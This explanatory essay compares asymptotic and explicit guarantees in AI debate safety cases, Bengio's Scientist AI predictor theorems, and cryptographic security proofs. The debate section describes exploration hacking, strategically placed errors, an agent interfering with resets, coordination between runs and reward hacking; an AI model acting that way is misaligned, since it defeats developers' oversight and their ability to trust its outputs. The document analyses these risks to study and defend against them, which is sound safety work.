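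| 3. In use, the error rate stays below ε | Number of decisions with continued training | Debates about every answer, error rates over time |
| 4. Errors at rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | None | Number of errors possible in a run, number needed for sabotage |

Claim 1 has three premises. First, an efficient pair of players at equilibrium must exist, which must be proved. Second, training must have levelled off, which developers can see from diminishing returns. Third, it must have levelled off at the equilibrium the theorem describes, not a worse one. Efficient algorithms can solve games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, but a neural network's strategies don't fit in one.

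Buhl and colleagues guess that the main danger is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They know of no robust way to rule it out. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward drops, the players had not reached equilibrium. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that they had, since the extra training may miss the same strategies. The test would also need great precision. If payoffs vary by about 0.1 between debates, measuring the average to within 2.4 millionths takes around 1.7 billion debates.

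**Claim 2** compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of the argument and asks a judge about every claim at the bottom. One premise is that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. The equilibrium theorem supports this premise if stability holds, but Buhl and colleagues have no evidence yet that it does. AISI suggests testing stability by making small changes to the inputs of real debates and measuring how much the outputs change.

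The other premise is that the full process would find the truth. It might not, because researchers know some things only from experience and cannot give a deductive argument for them. An argument can also use one word in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees one branch at a time won't notice. Judges' random mistakes average out over training, but the system learns to exploit systematic ones. Developers can add neurons or training steps, but they have no comparable way to bring human judgement to its limit. They can check judges' decisions against known answers in mathematics, though the results may not carry over to research questions. A second AI system would imitate the human judges for most of the training, so developers also have to show that it imitates them accurately.

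**Claim 3** relies on *online training*, in which debate and retraining continue while the system is in use. Let m be the most damage a single decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. If the reward signal were perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system would be at most of order mk√T, so the average loss per decision would go to zero as T grows. With an error rate of ε′ at equilibrium, the bound becomes mk√T + mε′T.

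Suppose the developers retrain every 100 decisions and ε′ is 10⁻⁴. If we again set the unknown constant to 1, the two terms after a million decisions are 100,000m and 100m. The first term is larger until about a trillion decisions. The real loss may be far below the bound, but for any realistic number of decisions, evidence of a low error rate would have to come from monitoring rather than this formula.

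**Claim 4** does not involve a limit. It depends on which answers are wrong as well as how many.

### A hundred errors, placed by chance or by choice

Suppose a system gives a million answers with an error rate of 10⁻⁴, so 100 are wrong. Suppose also that 100 of the answers are critical, meaning an error in one could do serious harm. If errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 0.01. But if the system can recognise the critical answers and choose where to err, all 100 can be wrong.

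A test on randomly chosen answers would give the same error rate in both cases. The overall rate does limit the error rate among critical answers, to 10⁻⁴ divided by the share of answers that are critical. That share is also 10⁻⁴, so the limit is 100 percent, which rules nothing out. To rule out even one critical error in a million answers, wherever the errors fall, the overall rate would have to be below one in a million. UK AISI recognises this problem, noting that learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed but a sufficiently advanced model could control them strategically.

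Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. They then restrict the safety case to *low-stakes* settings, where a few such errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. In their example, sabotaging a research project takes at least Z bad actions, and the developers must show that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

An average error rate is not quite enough to show this. With 10,000 actions per run and an error rate of 10⁻⁴, the agent makes one error per run on average. If Z is 5 and errors are independent, about 0.4 percent of runs contain enough errors for sabotage. But an agent with the same average could make five errors in 20 percent of runs and none in the rest. The case therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, or a Z high enough that even concentrated errors rarely reach it.

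Resetting the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues warn that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs, because they use the same model, might coordinate without communicating. Online training helps by removing behaviour that the debates catch. The developers would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them. This protects against chance mistakes by the judge, but not against a flaw that reliably fools the judge.

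None of this is enough if a single error can cause a disaster, because retraining would come too late. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the system takes one, but they are far from confident that this would work.

If a developer had evidence for all the premises, the claim could read: "At equilibrium, the agent answers at least 99.99 percent of questions from the training distribution correctly. We attach our evidence that training came close enough to equilibrium. The agent may be able to choose which questions it gets wrong, so we use it only where the errors possible in one run could not cause unacceptable harm." No developer can make this claim today, and Buhl and colleagues themselves say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

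### An objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, survey 13 documents, including the debate sketch, and criticise how alignment researchers use safety cases. They argue that these researchers justify safety cases by their success in industries such as nuclear power and aviation but leave out much of what those industries do. Engineers start a safety case during design and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. They identify the hazards, remove or reduce each one, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Alignment researchers mostly use a safety case to argue, once a model is finished, that it is safe to deploy because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than crash-free tests, are what make aircraft safe.

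This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to safety cases built on tests of a finished model, because the sketch's main evidence is about how developers train the system, and training continues during use. But the sketch covers only one hazard in detail, false research papers, and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments. Its four claims also include no step in which a named person accepts the remaining error rate. A developer could add that step and detailed arguments for the other hazards without changing the theorem.

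Feakins and colleagues do not recommend full formal verification instead. They expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, and AISI settles for an asymptotic guarantee for a similar reason.

### Experiments with judges and trained debaters

Human judgement is the least mathematical part of the case, and recent experiments suggest it is far from reliable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked human judges to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements.

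| Judge and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, while a single adviser did not. Even so, individual judges were wrong 42 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The theorem treats the judge's answers as the truth. The judge has to assess only narrow claims at the bottom of an argument, which should be easier than the questions in this experiment, but the experiment doesn't show how much easier. The mixed results for AI judges are a problem for the plan to have an AI system imitate human judgement during training.

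The debaters in this experiment followed instructions and had no training in debate, so they were probably far from an equilibrium. Other researchers have trained debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, Alice replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this line of work as the first evidence that debate training reduces *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing the task as intended) compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also report that when Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

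These debates are also short. The trained debaters exchange a solution, a criticism and a reply, which is much shallower than the five levels of subclaims in the example above. Irving said on the podcast that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours.

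## Scientist AI: one theorem in the limit and one for every training step

Debate tries to make honesty the winning strategy for an AI system that seeks a reward, whereas Scientist AI is a proposed system that would have no stake in what happens after it answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer path than general-purpose agents, and LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. Its core is a *predictor*, a program that only estimates probabilities. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give two mathematical results about the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. The first holds in the limit of infinite training, and the second holds at every training step but contains two constants that nobody knows how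 to measure.

### How the predictor and its guardrail work

Language models learn by imitating human text, and Bengio and colleagues worry that the models also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would receive text in a form that separates facts from claims. Measurements and proven theorems enter the data as facts, and almost everything else enters as a record that a particular source made a particular statement. The predictor has to explain these records, partly by estimating whether the claims in them are true. A user can then ask how likely a claim is to be true, instead of what a person would say about it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the result to a network of theories that people can query.

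The target of training is a *Bayesian posterior*. Every causal model of the world has a prior probability, which is higher for simpler models. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the model gives to the data, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The posterior for a dataset of n records, P_n, fixes the probability of every statement. Nobody can compute P_n exactly, so a predictor Q is trained to approximate it, with a loss that is zero only if Q equals P_n. The training process must never reward or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have in the world.

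A guardrail checks each answer before release. The developer specifies a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of H by a threshold α or more, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with withholding every answer. The increase is calculated with P_n, not the true probabilities, so a predictor that leads people into a hazard may not count as dangerous if the data contain no hint of that hazard.

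### The limit result and its two premises

The limit result assumes that the trained predictor Q approaches the ideal predictor P_n as training continues (the accuracy premise) and that a deployment guarded by P_n itself would keep risk at or below A_safe (the guardrail premise). If both hold, the risk with Q as the guardrail approaches the risk with P_n, so its limit is at most A_safe.

The accuracy premise comes without a rate, so it gives the weakest kind of support. Protecting against rare harms also requires very small prediction errors. Suppose P_n gives H a probability of one in a million if the system withholds an answer and one in a thousand if the system releases it. A predictor whose estimates are never off by more than 0.001 could give one in a million in both cases, and the guardrail would let the answer through.

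A gap also remains when P_n puts the increase at exactly α. The ideal guardrail withholds the answer, but an arbitrarily small error in Q can cause its release. Setting α slightly lower for the trained predictor fixes this, provided that withholding more answers never adds risk.

Checking each answer does not establish the guardrail premise, because small increases can add up. If the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.01, the total increase can be almost 10. That multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million probability to about 2 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume the premise for each harm and each deployment. They suggest dividing A_safe among a limited number of releases. For example, if A_safe is 0.1 and there are 1,000 releases, α would have to be 0.0001.

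Even if both premises hold, training might pass through dangerous predictors on the way to P_n, and every actual training run stops short of it. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted a result that also covers the intermediate predictors.

### A bound for every training step

Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe produce different predictors. The main theorem, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps. It sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss and uses two numbers:

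- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The theorem states that the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell at every step.

The proof starts from the probability that the predictor is dangerous after t steps, which is a sum over bands. Each term is the probability of being in a band times the share of dangerous predictors there. That share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so each term is at most C_bad × R_shell times the probability of the band. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so the total is at most C_bad × R_shell.

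For example, suppose 70 percent of runs are in a band where one in a million predictors was dangerous before training, and 30 percent are in a band where one in 100,000 was. If no band is worse and training has made the dangerous share in both bands 20 times larger, the true probability is 0.000074 and the bound is 0.0002.

### Two constants without values

The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. If there are finitely many bands, the inverse of the smallest nonzero initial share always works as C_bad, because no share can exceed 1. (Bands that start with no dangerous predictors cannot acquire any, because the theorem also assumes that training never reaches predictors that random initialisation could not produce.) But with that value, C_bad × R_shell is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem is useful only if C_bad is much smaller, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither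 C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly.

To measure C_bad, a developer would need to know what share of trained predictors are dangerous, and could then report that share without the theorem. R_shell is hard to measure because drawing random networks would almost never produce one in the low-loss bands where training ends up. For example, someone guessing at random answers all 1,000 of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. So although the theorem covers every finite step, it is not a finite bound, and a developer cannot calculate a risk from either it or the limit result.

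Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors should be small. To cause a difficult harm, a predictor has to underestimate risk on many related questions, and few predictors at a given loss make their errors on exactly those questions. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that predictors with goals fill an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors.

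The 2026 paper quantifies this for an idealised case in which a predictor's errors point in a random direction, with one dimension per question. Suppose 10,000 of a million questions matter for the harm. On average, those 10,000 account for 1 percent of the total squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when they account for at least 2 percent, the paper's formula limits the share of dangerous predictors to about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. But if errors tend to fall on these questions, so that their average share is already 2 percent, dangerous predictors are common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

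They also expect the logarithm of training's effect to be of the same order as the number of coordinated errors. If that logarithm were 10,000, training could make the dangerous share about 10⁴³⁴³ times larger, which would more than cancel the 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. If a dangerous predictor needed 10 percent of the error instead of 2, the limit would start at about 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound would still be tiny. Modest changes in quantities that nobody has measured can therefore determine whether the bound is tiny or vacuous.

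The main reason to expect a small C_bad is *consequence invariance*, which requires training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of equally likely futures. In one of the paper's examples, the predictions push a number left or right. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5, but it can steer the number to 0.

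Training can also favour dangerous predictors by accident if they share some feature that affects training, such as large gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether such features distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar losses. If they do, C_bad may be large.

This style of argument has also been used to reach the opposite conclusion, that AI systems will probably scheme because so many possible goals would lead them to. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 forum post, quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejecting this "counting argument". A count of possible predictors is informative only if training does not strongly favour some of them. Almost all the ways to label a set of new images are wrong, yet trained networks label most of the images correctly, so initialisation and training together can favour very rare predictors.

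### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R_shell might be with a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. In their example, severe damage to 100 initially healthy users requires the predictor to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

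But all of a predictor's answers come from the same weights, so one flaw can cause many errors. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned to treat a calm, supportive tone as a sign of safety and therefore approves all 10,000 replies, while the others each have an independent 0.9 percent chance of making each error. The share of predictors that make any given error is still 1 percent, but the share that make all 10,000 is now about 10⁻³. C_bad cannot be below 1 if any predictors are dangerous before training, so the theorem's bound is also at least 10⁻³. If training makes the flaw ten times as common, the risk is about 1 percent.

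A developer could detect the shared cause from error rates on pairs of replies, but not from error rates on single replies, which are the same in both cases. With independent errors, 0.01 percent of predictors would approve both of two given harmful replies, compared with about 0.11 percent with the shared flaw. Seeing the difference would require examining thousands of predictors, because testing one predictor more thoroughly does not show how common its flaws are.

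### A search that can refute but not certify

Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for evidence against a small R_shell. Researchers would initialise and train many predictors independently, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones, especially in the loss bands where training tends to end. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that they are rare there, but a search that found none would not certify it.

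Suppose a developer claims that one in a million predictors in a band is dangerous. Finding even one among 1,000 random draws would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of that would be only 0.1 percent if the claim were true. By the rule of three, supporting the claim with 95 percent confidence would take about three million draws without a dangerous predictor. The tester would also have to recognise every dangerous predictor drawn, but the definition of danger depends on P_n, which nobody can compute. A targeted search through possible weights takes less computation, but finding a dangerous predictor that way wouldn't show how common they are.

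Bengio and colleagues look for positive evidence in structural arguments and in sampling methods from statistical physics that can reach rare, low-loss bands. Such methods might make a claimed probability of one in a million testable, but no feasible sample could support a claim of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### An earlier pair of theorems

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also proves two bounds on the true probability that an action causes harm, one that holds only eventually and one that holds at every step. Both assume that a guardrail has the exact posterior over a list of theories, one of which is true.

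The limit theorem assumes i.i.d. observations. The method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After some number N of observations, which the theorem does not give, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. A different theory can then have the largest product only by predicting a higher probability of harm, so the chosen theory never underestimates the risk.

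The theorem for every training step does not require i.i.d. data. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among these theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never too low.

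Here the constant is sometimes known. In the paper's experiment, an agent chose among ten slot machines whose payouts depended on one of 1,024 equally likely patterns. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the theorem gives a finite bound. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α must be below about 4 × 10⁻³².

Such a small α makes the guardrail extremely cautious. In the experiment, a machine exploded if its payout was too high. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent often died when α was near 1, where the guardrail rejected few actions. At large values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance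 of causing an explosion.

The true theory must also be on the list. If a coin is fair but the list contains only two theories, that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails, the posterior keeps swinging between them no matter how many times the coin is tossed.

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed the effect of errors in approximating the posterior as an open problem. The 2026 theorem allows for such errors but measures harm with the posterior instead of the truth, so neither paper bounds the true risk from a trained predictor. The newer guardrail is also less cautious in principle because it averages over theories. If one of ten equally likely theories predicts a 90 percent chance of harm and the others predict none, the average is 9 percent, whereas the most pessimistic theory gives 90 percent.

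### What the 2026 paper claims

Bengio and colleagues are unusually explicit about what they have and haven't proved. They use "theorem" and "proposition" only for statements that follow from their definitions and requirements, and "claim", "argument" and "assumption" for informal ones. They say their accuracy claims are asymptotic in data and computing power, and leave corrections for finite amounts to future work. They specify what converting text into facts and claims must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they report no experiments on a trained predictor.

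The safety argument covers only misalignment that arises within a single predictor. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, and groups of interacting predictors. It also does not establish whether the data contain enough information for P_n to identify the relevant hazards.

The theorem also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview recorded before the paper came out, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post that also predates the theorem, argues that a Scientist AI would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents.

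LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. It adds that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and says that the paper proposes experiments to test them. But one of those conditions is that C_bad × R_shell is extremely small, and the theorem does not show that it is. A developer who had trained such a predictor could claim:

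"If at most a fraction R of random predictors at any given loss are dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C, the probability that our predictor is dangerous is at most C × R. We have measured neither C nor R. We searched 3,000 independently trained predictors and recognised none as dangerous, but we may have missed some. 'Dangerous' covers only hazards that could be inferred from our data."

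## Cryptography: replacing asymptotic proofs with explicit numbers

The bound for Scientist AI contains two constants that nobody can measure. Security proofs in cryptography long had a similar gap. They showed that breaking a scheme becomes infeasible as its keys get longer, but not how long the keys have to be. Since the 1990s, some cryptographers have worked out the missing numbers. This sometimes gave a usable key length, but in other cases it showed that a well-known theorem guaranteed nothing at the key lengths people had in mind.

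### Turning a forger into a problem solver

Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography are hard. Cryptographers therefore prove that if someone could break a scheme, they could also solve a problem that experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently. The proof is a *reduction*, an algorithm that solves the problem by running the attacker as a subroutine.

*The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) studies reductions for digital signatures. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The paper's schemes use RSA, where the public key consists of an exponent e and a number N, the product of two large primes. Anyone can raise a number x to the power e and take the remainder on division by N, but recovering x from the result seems infeasible without the secret key. In the *full-domain hash*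 (FDH) scheme, a public hash function turns the message into a random-looking number y, and the signature is the x for which this calculation gives y. Anyone can check a signature by repeating the calculation and comparing the result with y.

Suppose a forger can request signatures on some messages and then sign a new one without the key. The reduction receives a random y and has to find the matching x. It runs the forger and answers all of its requests itself:

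1. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the reduction picks a random number, raises it to the power e and returns the remainder. It can sign this message later because it already knows the number it started from.
2. For one message, chosen at random in advance, it returns y instead.
3. If the forger then forges a signature on that message, the signature is the x that the reduction needs. Otherwise the reduction fails.

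If the forger deals with q messages, the reduction has put y in the right place with probability 1/q, so it succeeds only 1/q as often as the forger. The argument also treats the hash function as a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the *random oracle model*.

### Why the asymptotic theorem does not give a key length

Let k be the length of the key in bits. An attacker runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of k. A probability is *negligible* if, for every exponent c, it eventually falls below 1/k^c as k grows. The standard asymptotic theorem states that if every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of solving the underlying problem, then every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible chance of breaking the scheme. The theorem holds for FDH because a polynomial-time forger can handle at most a power of k messages, and a negligible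 probability multiplied by a power of k is still negligible.

Like any statement about a limit, this can be true of a scheme that anyone can break at every key length in use. The definitions also leave out some attackers that would worry a user. An attack that takes 2^(k/1000) steps on a k-bit key is not polynomial, so it does not contradict the theorem, but it breaks a 10,000-bit key in 1,024 steps.

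Even if the underlying problem is hard at the chosen key length, the proof may not guarantee that the scheme is secure, because the reduction may be too slow or fail too often. Suppose the reduction takes k⁴ times as long as the attacker, where k is the key length in bits. The asymptotic theorem ignores this factor because it is polynomial, but for a 1,024-bit key it is 2^40, or about a trillion. A one-hour attack on the scheme would then give an algorithm that solves the underlying problem in about 125 million years. Such an algorithm is consistent with the problem being hard, so the proof would not rule out the attack.

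### Stating time, probability and loss

Bellare and Rogaway replaced "polynomial" and "negligible" with quantities that a user can fill in. They call RSA (t′, ε′)-secure if no algorithm that runs for time t′ can recover x with probability above ε′. A signature scheme is (t, q_sig, q_hash, ε)-secure if a forger who runs for time t, sees q_sig signatures and computes q_hash hashes succeeds with probability at most ε. For FDH, they derive

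ε = (q_sig + q_hash) × ε′,

and t is t′ minus the time the reduction needs for its own work, which they also give explicitly.

For example, suppose a forger can obtain 2^30 signatures and compute 2^60 hashes. If the chance of inverting RSA in the available time is 2^(−61), the formula limits the chance of a forgery to about 1/2, which Bellare and Rogaway consider inadequate. If the inversion chance is 2^(−59), the limit is 2, which is vacuous, like a PAC-Bayes bound above 100 percent. Lowering the limit to 2^(−40) requires an inversion chance of 2^(−100), and therefore a longer key.

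They also changed the scheme to get a better proof. In their probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), the signer mixes a fresh random seed into the message before hashing it. The reduction can build y into its answer to every hash request, multiplied by a different disguising factor each time, so almost any forgery leads to the x it needs. Doing this for FDH would leave the reduction unable to sign anything. In PSS, it can answer a signature request by choosing a new seed whose hash the forger has not seen and leaving y out of that hash. If the random seed and internal hash are long enough, the chance of a forgery is almost as low as the chance of inverting RSA, however many signatures and hashes the forger gets.

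For an attacker allowed the same number of signatures and hashes, they calculated that FDH needs a 3,447-bit modulus N to match the guarantee PSS gives with 1,024 bits, which was a recommended size in 1996. RSA signing time grows roughly as the cube of the modulus length, so FDH's looser proof makes signing about 40 times as slow for a user who wants the same guarantee.

### A loss of 2^40

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, combine time and probability into a single measure of loss. If an attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction solves the underlying problem in time T′ with probability ε′, the *tightness gap* is (T′ε)/(Tε′). A proof is *tight* if this ratio is small. For FDH with the figures above, the ratio is about 2^60, and nearly all of it comes from guessing where to put y.

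Cryptographers describe a problem as having 128-bit hardness if the best known way to solve it takes about 2^128 operations. If the tightness gap is 2^40, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 2^128/2^40 = 2^88 operations. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 11 trillion years for 2^128 operations and about 10 years for 2^88. The scheme therefore has an 88-bit guarantee, although its designers may describe it as based on a 128-bit problem.

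If a security proof loses 40 bits, a 128-bit guarantee requires a problem with 168-bit hardness. The necessary increase in key length depends on how quickly the problem gets harder as the key grows. If solving it takes 2^(k/8) operations for a k-bit key and the loss is k⁴, the key grows from 1,024 to about 1,360 bits. RSA needs a larger increase because each added bit slows the best factoring algorithms much less.

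### A generator with a negative security bound

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits for encryption. It starts from a secret number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by n, a product of two primes. It outputs the last few bits of each remainder. The security proof shows that anyone who could tell the output from truly random bits could also factor n. Squaring is slow, so users want to take as many bits as possible from each result.

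The asymptotic theorem allows O(log log n) bits per squaring, which means at most some constant times log log n once n is large enough. Koblitz and Menezes report that people took this to mean 9 bits for a 768-bit n, since log₂(log₂ n) is about 9.6. But the notation doesn't specify the constant. If it were 0.1, the limit would be less than one bit. The theorem also doesn't show that a 768-bit n is large enough for the bound to apply.

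Koblitz and Menezes then evaluated the best explicit versions of the theorem for a 768-bit n and 9 bits per squaring. One guarantees security only against attackers whose running time is below a huge negative number. In the other, the limit is 2 raised to a large negative power, a tiny fraction of one operation. No attacker can run in so little time, so both guarantees are vacuously true. A time bound can become negative because such proofs subtract the reduction's work from the time needed to solve the problem, as Bellare and Rogaway's formula for t does.

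The security proofs for some lattice schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, have a similar limitation. A theorem by Regev relates the average difficulty of the problem these schemes use to the hardest cases of another lattice problem. For one reasonable choice of parameters, Koblitz and Menezes cite a tightness gap of 2^504, which means the guaranteed average difficulty is the difficulty of those hardest cases divided by 2^504. Unless the hardest cases take more than 2^504 operations, the theorem guarantees no more than one operation of work, which is useless as a security guarantee.

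### When a loose proof is a warning

A scheme with a loose proof may still be strong, because there may be a tighter proof that nobody has found. Bellare and Rogaway say they do not know how to prove a better bound for FDH, but they still rank it above the industry standards of the time, which had no proof even with an ideal hash function. They knew of no attack on those standards either. FDH with 1,024 bits therefore gives users a weaker guarantee than PSS, though it may be just as secure.

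In other cases the gap corresponds to a real attack. Many proofs cover only a single user, but an attacker may need to break into just one of n accounts. For message authentication codes, which let two people with a shared key detect altered messages, a natural proof for n users loses a factor of n. Koblitz and Menezes describe an attack that is n times faster than the fastest general attack on one user. With a million users, the scheme loses about 20 bits of security, the full loss that the proof allows.

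The security argument for the stream cipher QUAD failed in different ways at different parameter sizes. It relied on a loose proof based on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. Other researchers examined three parameter sets for which QUAD's designers had reported speeds. They broke the cipher with the first set, solved the underlying equations with the second, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing for the third, although they found no attack on it.

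The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme based on the same kind of equations, were more careful. They wrote that their asymptotic proof could not support specific parameters, but was evidence that the general approach leads to a secure scheme. They chose the parameters from the fastest known attacks on the equations, aiming for 128-bit security. In 2019, Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge signatures in 2^95 operations, about nine billion times fewer than the intended 2^128. The proof remained correct because the attack still takes exponential time.

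### What the asymptotic proof is for

Goldreich (2006) gives a forceful defence of rigorous proofs in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a reply to an earlier paper by Koblitz and Menezes. He argues that intuition is especially unreliable in cryptography because attackers act after the design is finished and look for whatever the designer failed to imagine. The designer can reasonably assume limits on an attacker's computing power, but not a particular strategy. A proof replaces a judgement about a complicated system with a judgement about a simple problem, which is easier to get right.

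Goldreich's best example is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Researchers defined it before they knew whether it was possible for any hard problem. They then proved the counterintuitive result that it is possible if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Key length hardly matters when the question is whether something is possible at all. An asymptotic theorem shows that the design is sound in principle, which makes a practical version worth looking for. The asymptotic guarantees that alignment researchers want for debate could be useful in the same way.

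Goldreich does not defend using such theorems to choose parameters. He calls the polynomial-time convention convenient but inessential, and warns against making a "fetish" of it. Explicit limits on time and computing power are more cumbersome but more accurate, and they show how much overhead a reduction adds. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. They would prefer to call proofs "arguments", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty.

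The two sides agree that a user needs the numbers, but they disagree about what to do when a proof conflicts with common sense. Koblitz and Menezes give an example from elliptic-curve cryptography, in which keys are points on a mathematical curve. If all users share one curve, there is a tight proof that finding any one user's secret key is as hard as finding a particular user's. If each user picks a different curve, no tight proof is known. Koblitz and Menezes consider it absurd to conclude that sharing a curve is safer. Goldreich's general objection is that they treat such judgements as knowledge. Someone can accept that objection and still use separate curves, since a missing proof is not evidence of a weakness, but they would have to present the choice as a judgement.

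### The hardness estimate can change

A concrete security statement gives a finite bound only after someone supplies a figure for how hard the underlying problem is. That figure comes from the best known attacks, and nobody can prove that no better attack exists.

The hardness estimate also has to apply to the kind of attacker in the proof. In 2006, Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a message authentication code, and concluded that the version based on the SHA-1 hash function was secure up to about 2^60 queries. But the reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. The estimate therefore had to hold even against attackers who are given such information, and Bellare had based his on the best attack that doesn't use it. Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation and got a guarantee of at most 2^30 queries, which they consider of little practical value.

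Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a US standard on quantum-resistant signatures. The Claude Mythos Preview model found it while working with a researcher; experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. For the small HAWK-256 version, it reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains true that no polynomial-time attack on HAWK is known, but keys would have to be twice as long to provide the same security.

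Other conditions can't be stated as numbers. Lindell proved in 2009 that the procedure by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key was secure. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that gives both devices the key 0 with a probability of 25 percent. No key length would have prevented it, because the devices exchange points with two coordinates, and the proof assumed that they check both, but real devices checked only one.

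The random oracle model is another such condition, though the two sides reverse positions on it. Goldreich argues that a proof with an ideal hash function is no evidence of security with a real one, and would prefer to abolish the model. Koblitz and Menezes trust it more than some other common idealisations, including the one in the Bluetooth proof. The explicit numbers for FDH and PSS depend entirely on the random oracle model.

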